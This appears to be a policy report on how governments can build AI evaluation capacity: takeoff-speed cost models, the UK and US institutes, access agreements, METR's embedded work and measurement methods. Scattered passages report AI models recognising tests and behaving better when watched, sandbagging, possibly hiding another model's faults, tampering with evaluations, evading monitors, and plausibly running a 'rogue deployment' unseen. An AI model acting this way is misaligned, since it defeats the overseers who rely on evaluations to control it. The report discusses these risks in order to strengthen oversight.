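|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (years) | 0.5 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
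| Middling (months) | 0.3 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Fast (weeks to days) | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In a slow takeoff, a government that starts building evaluation capacity late still has time to build most of what it needs. In a moderate takeoff, it finishes too late to do much good. In a fast takeoff, it builds nothing in time, and even existing capacity helps only a little, in uses that don't depend on early warning.

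Building now has an expected advantage of 32. If it costs 5 more than building later, the net advantage is 27. The fast case contributes only 2 of the 32, so even if capacity were useless in a fast takeoff, the net advantage would still be 25.

The middling case is less likely than the slow one but contributes just as much to the expected advantage, because an early start makes the most difference when takeoff lasts for months. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow to middling raises the expected advantage from 32 to 36. Someone who shifts from expecting a takeoff of years to expecting one of months therefore has more reason to build evaluation capacity early.

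### Adding false reassurance

So far, we have assumed that evaluation capacity can waste money but can't do harm. Suppose that in a fast takeoff it also gives people unjustified confidence in a system's safety, and that this confidence does harm *h*. The fast case has a probability of 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.2*h*. Building now is still better than waiting if 0.2*h* is less than 27, which means *h* must be below 135.

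This margin may be less generous than it looks, even though 135 is more than capacity is worth in a slow takeoff. The units could represent very large stakes. If 100 means lowering the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, an *h* of 135 means that false reassurance raises that chance by 1.35 percentage points in a fast takeoff. That seems high, but not impossible if a developer went ahead with a dangerous system because it had passed its tests.

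The margin almost disappears if a fast takeoff is certain. In that case, building now gains 10 and costs 5, so it is worthwhile only if *h* is below 5. On the same scale, 5 equals a one-in-2,000 increase in the chance of catastrophe. Making it cheaper to build early wouldn't help much, because the limit would rise only to 10 even if early capacity cost nothing extra.

Most people are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose *h* is 30, and the slow and middling cases stay in their original proportion of five to three. If takeoff isn't fast, building now gains 37.5 on average, or 32.5 after the extra cost. If takeoff is fast, it loses 25 (a gain of 10, minus 5 for the cost and 30 for the harm). If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the government breaks even when

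32.5 × (1 − p) = 25 × p

which gives a *p* of about 57%. If the chance of a fast takeoff is higher than that, building now does more harm than good. With an *h* of 60, the answer changes at about 37%, and with an *h* of 100, at about 25%.

Most of the case for building evaluation capacity now comes from not knowing how fast takeoff will be. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 20% likely can support building it without having worked out how evaluation would help during one. Someone who is 80% confident in a fast takeoff should support it only if *h* is below about 13. Someone who is certain of a fast takeoff needs a separate argument that the capacity would do enough good within a few days to outweigh any false confidence it inspires.

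The model can also be used to estimate roughly whether a government should wait for better forecasts. With an *h* of 30, knowing the takeoff speed in advance would let the government avoid a loss of 25 in the fast case, which has a 20% chance, so the knowledge is worth 5. Waiting until the danger is plain would give up 21. By Bernanke's rule, the government should wait for even a perfect forecast only if the delay would give up less than 5.

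### What the model leaves out

The model includes harm from false reassurance only in a fast takeoff, on the assumption that people in a slower one would have time to discover their mistake. That may be too optimistic. If false reassurance did the same harm at every speed, building now would be worthwhile only if *h* were below 27, instead of below 135.

The model also assumes that capacity keeps its value until a government needs it. In practice, tests go out of date and skilled people leave. Suppose capacity loses a fifth of its value each year and the danger arrives after three years. Capacity built now would then be worth about half its original value, or 36 on average, while new capacity begun late would still be worth 38. Building now would be a mistake, even before counting the extra cost. A government can avoid this loss by continuing to pay for new tests and staff, but at an extra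 cost of 5 a year, this would use up the advantage of 32 in a little over six years. The model therefore supports early building much more strongly for someone who expects takeoff within a few years than for someone who expects it in twenty.

For people who expect takeoff within a year or so, though, the model makes building now look better than it is. It assumes that the government has finished building by the time takeoff begins, and it treats the speed of takeoff as independent of its start date, although an early takeoff is more likely to be a fast one.

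Governments can build evaluation capacity in stages. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results about option value need modifying when decision-makers can develop something by degrees. Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, modelled projects whose owners can adjust their spending as news arrives. Governments could do the same with evaluation, starting with whatever takes longest to create and expanding if AI progress speeds up. This would limit the damage from being wrong, so it generally makes starting now more attractive.

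The comparison with waiting also leaves out what else the government could do with the same people and money. Building now has a net advantage of 27 over building later, but if the same experts could do work worth 40 by improving security at developers, the government should put them there instead, even if that means building evaluation capacity too late.

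## Testing institutions and expertise

How much a government loses by waiting depends on how long evaluation capacity takes to build. The best available evidence is the history of the British and American institutes, which are both about three years old. A government that spends freely can apparently have a working team in under a year and a very good one in about three, while a government that spends little can take just as long and end up with much less capacity.

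### How the UK built AISI

In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million of funding, as Computer Weekly reported. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had one AI researcher. By the end of October the taskforce had tripled its research team and was working with 11 outside organisations, according to Hogarth (2023). It became the AI Safety Institute in November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

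After almost eight months in operation, the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

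The premise that capacity takes years to build is too strong if "capacity" means a team that can run some useful tests. But the UK had unusually good conditions. The taskforce had funding before it had staff, the prime minister supported it, and it could operate as a "start-up inside government" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Eight months is also a long time in AI, because at the current pace models' time horizons would more than quadruple before a government ran its first tests.

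### The same three years in the United States

The Biden administration created the American institute in November 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, describes mostly disruption after that. The first director left soon after President Trump took office in January 2025, and the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute CAISI that June. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

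In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre, by then renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

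By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to see what a model can do.

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of capacity because one evaluation might be a brief check and another might take weeks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But it points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Secrecy could explain part of the gap, but money probably explains more.

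### Budgets and staff

Most of the following figures come from IFP, which worked out what CAISI would need for the jobs the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. The figures for the House bill come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Budget | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 10 |
| The same, plus its share of a temporary loan | 15 |
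| House bill to put CAISI into law | 20 |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | 84 |
| AISI, at October 2026 exchange rates | about 89 |
| What the House bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs | about 100 |

IFP would give the equipped version 184 staff. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. That comes to about $65 million for all 184. Adding 10% for overheads, and then 18% for contracts, grants and computing power, brings the total to $84 million. By the same formula, CAISI's current $15 million would pay for about 33 people.

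IFP chose its staffing levels by talking to evaluation organisations and comparing CAISI with institutes such as AISI. It didn't estimate how much the 100th or 180th evaluator would add. The $84 million is therefore a good estimate of what an American AISI would cost, but it doesn't show when extra spending stops being worthwhile.

### Why hiring is slow

More money would not solve the hiring problem by itself. In 2023 the British taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to work for the government. It wrote in a report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". The appeal to mission seems to have worked. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

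US pay rules make recruiting harder. IFP expects that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum, which NIST can do only through special hiring powers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" rather than whole careers. Short stays would probably attract better candidates, but a centre that relies on them has to keep replacing experienced staff.

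Some evaluators also need security clearances, which can take many months to get, because CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings. Buildings are a constraint too. Goldman cites a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation that found many of NIST's facilities fell below acceptable building standards.

The budget process is even slower. Officials prepared the president's $27 million request for CAISI before Anthropic released Mythos, so the amount does not reflect that release, which convinced much of Washington that CAISI mattered. The House bill's figure is $20 million, which Transformer attributes to a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee had set. The bill's sponsor proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it.

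The dismissal of Collin Burns may have done more damage than any of these rules. Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The people best qualified to test advanced models have mostly worked for the companies that make them, and a researcher with a well-paid job at one of those companies would have to think hard before taking a post they could lose in four days.

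### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The best example of what a mature institute can do is the AI Security Institute's (AISI) test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

One of AISI's tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

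Each of those challenges tests a single skill, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

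Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps completed is probably a better guide to the difference between the models, because it also counts progress in failed attempts. The results may understate what Mythos Preview can do, since AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt and its performance was still improving at the limit.

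But the range was easier than many real targets. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

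Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, which focused on technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI was careful not to conclude much from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network.

### What the evaluation owed to earlier work

AISI published these results in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. A team formed in early 2026 probably could not have done the same, but some parts of the work depended on an early start much more than others.

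Staff and access probably depended on it most. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers have little reason to hand an unreleased model with dangerous skills to people they have never worked with. (A long relationship is no guarantee, since Anthropic reportedly withheld a later model from AISI in September.)

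The tests also took time to develop. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and built the ranges once those challenges no longer resembled the attacks it was worried about. A new team could have borrowed the challenges fairly quickly, but it would have had more trouble producing a realistic 32-step range and checking that it worked.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) record of past results helps in judging whether a new model is a real jump in capability. For example, AISI reports that the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. The record was less useful for the Mythos evaluation because the charts go back to models from 2022 only for the easier tasks. For the harder tasks, they start with models from August 2025.

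A latecomer could also rebuild much of the record by testing old models that are still available. AISI's results for "The Last Ones" include GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. The latecomer would permanently lack only the results for models that developers have withdrawn.

Later institutes should be able to build capacity faster than the AI Security Institute (AISI) did. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and in June 2026 it began publishing more of its evaluation tools. Several countries asked to learn from AISI after the Mythos results. They can copy the tools within weeks, but they will still have to recruit staff and persuade developers to cooperate.

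### What lasts and what goes out of date

Individual tests lose their value fastest. AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. METR added longer tasks to its main test suite in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

Whole methods can also fail. METR had been running trials to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, but some programmers refused to take part or kept certain work out of the study because they expected AI to make that work faster. The trials therefore probably underestimated the speed-up.

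Under IFP's budget, CAISI would hire most of its test-builders early, because IFP expects finished tests to run for "many years" before they need major updates. This seems wrong for any test that measures how capable the best models are. CAISI would have to keep paying for most of the test-building, so a government that treated it as a one-off cost would end up with a large team running obsolete tests.

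Secure facilities last much longer, and so do procedures for handling unreleased models and sharing results across government. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies can't set up this kind of coordination at short notice unless they already use a system for it. The response to Mythos supports their argument. According to IFP, the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks after its release, despite more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level of hacking ability.

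Expertise also lasts, but only while the experts stay. The first director of the American institute went on to work for Anthropic. The 20% annual loss of value assumed earlier for capacity as a whole is probably too low for tests and too high for buildings and procedures. For staff, the rate depends mainly on how well the government treats them.

### Could a government hire experts in a crisis?

A sceptic could use AISI's history to argue for waiting to build testing capacity. If the UK went from one researcher to testing unreleased models in eight months without a crisis, a frightened government ought to be much faster. It could suspend its hiring rules, borrow staff from universities and companies, and pay whatever the experts asked.

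This would work for some of the staff, but the best candidates work for developers, and developers would least want to lose them during a takeoff. Those who did come would be assessing their former colleagues' work, perhaps while still owning shares in the company. IFP considers several emergency measures that are already legal, such as temporary transfers from other agencies, and thinks they would not be enough even for the $26 million version of CAISI.

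An emergency team would also need tests, computing power, a secure place to work and a model to examine. Even then, it might spend its first weeks arguing about what to look for. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that a quick reaction would depend on agreeing in advance which harms matter and which methods of detecting them are valid.

A reserve corps is a better version of the same idea. The government would recruit experts who have other jobs, vet them in advance, settle their conflicts of interest, and bring them in for regular exercises with its permanent evaluators. Former staff would be natural members. This makes "tours of duty" more attractive, because people who left could still help in an emergency.

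Training a corps of 100 reservists for two weeks a year would cost around $1.3 million plus vetting, based on IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for each employee. That is less than a tenth of CAISI's current budget, and the corps would have perhaps three times as many people as CAISI can now afford to employ.

A reserve of evaluators might cut the time needed to enlarge a testing team from months to days, which would make it one of the few hiring policies that could matter in a takeoff of weeks. It couldn't replace the permanent institute, which would still need staff to maintain the tests and run the exercises. Reservists also wouldn't help much if they all worked for developers and their employers needed them on the same day. Academics and former government evaluators would be more dependable.

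### Will AI do the evaluating?

The more serious objection is that governments may be hiring people for work that AI will soon do. Evaluators spend much of their time running tests, trying different ways to get the best performance out of a model, and reading hundreds of pages of its output to see whether it cheated. Models can already do a good deal of this. They were still poor at designing new evaluations when METR tested them in 2026, but given the pace of progress, that result could be out of date within a year.

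It is harder to automate checking whether an automated evaluator is right. METR had AI agents pursue a hidden task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to catch them. The monitor's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. This is a problem for an outside institute, because a developer's newest internal model may be more capable than any model the institute can use to check it. The gap would probably widen during a fast takeoff.

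An institute could ask to use the developer's best model as the evaluator, but that model might share the faults of the one it was testing, or even help hide them. Models can often detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR has started to study how well models could tamper with evaluations.

Automation would therefore speed up creating and running tests, but it would do little to speed up gaining access to models, setting up secure facilities or earning the trust of ministers. IFP's formula leaves a little under $6 million of the $84 million for computing power, which looks low if AI will do most of the testing. A government that expects this should plan for fewer than 184 people and much more computing power. Its staff will need to notice when the automated evaluator has missed something, and they will learn to do that mostly by running evaluations themselves while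 models are still weak enough to check.

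## Access agreements

An access agreement lets an outside body test a developer's models or examine its internal information. Without one, even a government with excellent testers may have nothing important for them to test, because the most capable models often stay inside the companies that made them for weeks or months before anyone else can use them. Most existing agreements are voluntary, and many centre on a model's public release, so they suit a takeoff of years much better than one of weeks.

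### What each level of access can show

The least an evaluator can have is what any customer has, and the most is something close to what an employee has.

| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Querying a finished model | What can the public do with this model today? |
| Testing a model before release | What would the public be able to do if the developer released it? |
| Testing with safeguards reduced | What could someone do who got past the model's defences? |
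| Seeing its reasoning and training information | Why did the model behave as it did, and was it holding back? |
| Examining models used only inside the company | What can the best existing models do, and how does the company use them? |
| Placing staff inside the company | Is the company doing what it tells the public it is doing? |

Evaluators can query a released model without a special agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions that CAISI has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so testers can also strip out the safeguards. But by the time testers can do this, the model is public and nobody can recall it.

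Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix what the testers find. But if the safeguards are on, a refusal is hard to interpret. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be unable to help, or it may be able to but blocked by safeguards that a clever attacker might get past. Testers can tell which is true by testing the model with its safeguards reduced.

Evaluators also can't tell from a model's answers whether it cheated or underperformed on purpose. METR looked for signs of both in GPT-5's written reasoning. Evaluators can interpret such reasoning better if they know how the model was trained. For example, if a developer has trained a model to avoid suspicious-looking thoughts, the absence of those thoughts is weak evidence that the model is honest.

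Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without people knowing. Tests of public models could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends on what the companies' own agents can do and where they work.

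Evaluators inside a company can also watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 six METR employees started working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. During three weeks of deep access at OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

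Working on site doesn't guarantee evaluators the other kinds of access in the table. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, its team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica.

### What the US agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American access agreements in 2024, with the institute that later became CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that these partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record what the parties intend to do without binding them.

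The main terms, published by NIST, let CAISI evaluate models before release, keep assessing them afterwards and do research with the developers. The later assessments matter because users keep finding ways to get more out of a released model. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where officials could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

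These terms are useful and would take a long time to negotiate from scratch. However, NIST's announcement specifies no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release, and it describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary. CAISI has tested some models before their release, but the announcement doesn't say whether a developer must offer its best internal model or can choose which ones to share. Meta was not among the five signatories, although it had given METR access to its internal models earlier that year.

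The government may have had little choice but to make the agreements voluntary. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let the president require testing and found no convincing one. Their best candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had relied on in 2023 to require tests. The Act lets officials gather information from industry, but mostly by taking testimony and inspecting books, records and property, to find weak points in military supply chains. Ball and Frazier doubt that it lets officials force a company to hand over a model.

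They propose a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model could threaten important computer systems, the government's cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help the likely victims prepare. Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree because no company wants to be the one that skipped the test before a wave of cyberattacks. (The executive order of June 2026 asked for 30 days, also voluntarily.)

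That incentive is probably strong for a model that millions of people will use. It is much weaker for a model that a company keeps to itself, because the public won't know if the company skips a test.

### Powers to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough or it is investigating a serious risk, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

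The European Commission's arrangement is much firmer than a memorandum, because a developer that no longer wants to cooperate can't end it without giving up its European customers. The Commission can also get expertise from METR, which gives technical assistance to its AI Office.

The powers have two weaknesses. They are slow, because the Commission has to give its reasons and set a deadline, and the developer can contest the decision in court. They are also weaker for models not yet on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could argue at length over whether the Commission may inspect a model a company uses only for its own research.

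Some members of Congress want compulsory testing in the United States. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the most advanced systems join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to supply material such as code, training data and model weights on request, and deploying a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The House bill on CAISI would instead write the centre into law, making it harder for a later administration to close. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

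### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best public test of what deep access can achieve. The team was equivalent to only about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

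Anthropic provided staff interviews and a good deal of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, the benchmark scores of internal models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

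METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

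Access to newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make that hard to believe. Whether there was a single jump or a lasting acceleration matters a great deal for forecasting takeoff.

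The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two, and no outsider could have discovered this by testing models.

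METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic ended this check before METR reached a conclusion. That is a serious omission. IFP suggests that in an emergency developers should move computing power from automated research to safety work, but nobody could hold them to a promise to do so without a way of measuring the split. METR was also unsure how well benchmark scores reflect ability at messier, real-world work.

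The public could check even less, because Anthropic redacted what it said was confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which anyone predicting takeoff speed would want. The *Frontier Risk Report* had far fewer important redactions. Deeper access seems to produce findings that are harder to publish, so the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Government evaluators with clearances could help, because a developer might let them read material it won't publish. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report.

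Critics doubt that an arrangement like this counts as oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The comparison is poor because bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank can't remove them.

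METR's work since then supports both sides. Although it has no legal authority, METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, which a compliant evaluator probably would not have done. But when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could only report that it had. METR has also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

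### How the EU lost access to Mythos

In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU lost that access within days. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users the next day.

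Neither Anthropic nor the EU had broken the agreement or wanted to end it. The European Commission had few options. It said it was assessing the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026).

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, that kept an earlier preview version while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. The ban did not distinguish users who would handle the model carefully from those who wouldn't.

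The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Chatham House presumed that the EU would then regain access, but this took much longer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after selected partners. The ban may not explain the whole delay. At the current pace, three months is most of the time it takes for models' time horizons to double.

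Limits on foreign access to a model like Mythos affect cybersecurity agencies, which want it mainly for defence, and Chatham House notes that they also affect other countries' AI safety institutes. The limits could disrupt American evaluators too, since the June ban covered foreign employees of US companies and a testing team may well include some.

The Commission's new powers, which began in August, would not have prevented any of this. Even now, a developer could not comply with a European demand for a model if American law forbade it. Agreements between governments would be more durable than agreements between a foreign government and a company. Chatham House describes attempts at the G7 to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, though access under a scheme run by Washington would still depend on the US government's decisions.

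### What would still work in a fast takeoff

Access takes much longer to arrange than to use, which is a good reason to arrange it early. The EU negotiated for weeks before it even received an offer, and security clearances can take longer still. Developers also need time to become confident that evaluators can keep secrets. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator without a history of handling such incidents well would struggle to win a developer's trust during a crisis. An evaluator who already has a clearance, a login and the right contacts could start examining a new model on the day it finishes training.

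In a fast takeoff, access agreements based on public release would probably fail first, because a developer might use its best models for AI research and have no reason to release them. CAISI would then see those models only if the developer offered them. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not enough.

The usual testing windows would also be too long if progress were much faster. At the current doubling time of about 3.6 months, the best models become roughly 20% more capable, measured by time horizon, over a 30-day test. If capability doubled every two weeks, they would be more than four times as capable by the end of the test, and the result would describe a model the developer had stopped using.

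A developer could not cancel European-style powers, but a formal demand, a deadline and an appeal could easily take longer than a takeoff of several weeks. If the law allows it, the Commission would do better to use its powers beforehand to obtain standing access than to save them for the emergency.

Embedded evaluators are best placed to notice a takeoff as it happens, since they can see internal models and the research those models are doing. But their access has the weakest legal protection. A developer in the middle of a takeoff would have more secrets to protect, more competitive pressure and less time for outside evaluators, so it might end their access just when it became most valuable.

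A notice period would partly solve this. If developers had to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing access, evaluators could stay throughout a takeoff that lasted weeks, and the notice itself would be a warning. Agreements could also take effect when a company starts using a model internally, or when a model reaches a given score, so developers could not avoid a test by postponing a release. Neither change requires new technology or much money, though in a voluntary agreement the developer would have to consent to both. A notice period would not stop a government from banning access, as the American government did in June.

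The evaluators would then need permission to report what they found. Anthropic can require METR's embedded team to redact some sensitive findings, and it says that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. In ordinary work, a few days of discussion about redactions does little harm. But if a takeoff lasted only a week, an alarming finding that took four days to clear would be almost useless by the time it was reported. An agreement meant for that situation would have to name officials whom the evaluators may call immediately, without asking the company first.

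## A shared science of measurement

Access lets evaluators test a model, but the result settles few disputes if a developer, its rivals and foreign governments all have reasons to doubt it. People who distrust one another can still use the same measurement if they agree beforehand on how to make it and how wrong it might be. For example, two countries that wanted to slow AI research together would each need to check whether the other was doing so. Agreements like this could matter even without any warning of danger. The methods available in 2026 are good enough to show that AI is improving fast, but too imprecise for many of the rules people want to base on them.

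### What a usable measurement needs

A measurement is valid if it captures what people care about. Pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, is not a valid measure of overall ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks.

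A measurement is reliable if it gives about the same answer when repeated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's software to fix the same problems. Any test that rates difficulty by human working time can therefore give very different results depending on whom the testers hire.

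Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. In its main set of hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task, so that it can compare results over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million. The capped score is suitable for following a trend, but it would be a poor reason to call a model safe. (Elicitation is harder still if a model recognises the test and holds back.)

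Results are comparable if the same number means the same thing at different laboratories. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models in November 2026, but Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company measured it on text from its own codebase. Loss depends on the text as well as the model, so if a rival ran the same test on its own code, its result would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

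Testers also have to state how large the error could be. METR publishes confidence intervals, but its original analysis treated the human completion times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%. METR had also averaged only the successful attempts, which makes tasks that many people failed look easier than they are. Accounting for the failures raised models' scores by 28 to 47%.

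Any of these weaknesses gives someone grounds to reject an unwelcome result. A developer near a limit would prefer that testers use weak elicitation, while its competitors would prefer strong elicitation. They are more likely to agree on a procedure before they know what result it will produce.

### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the most influential attempt at a common unit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

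METR begins by timing skilled people on a set of tasks. The original study had 170 tasks, ranging from a second to 30 hours, and more than 800 human attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then runs each model on each task about eight times, records the successes, and fits this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and β describes how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

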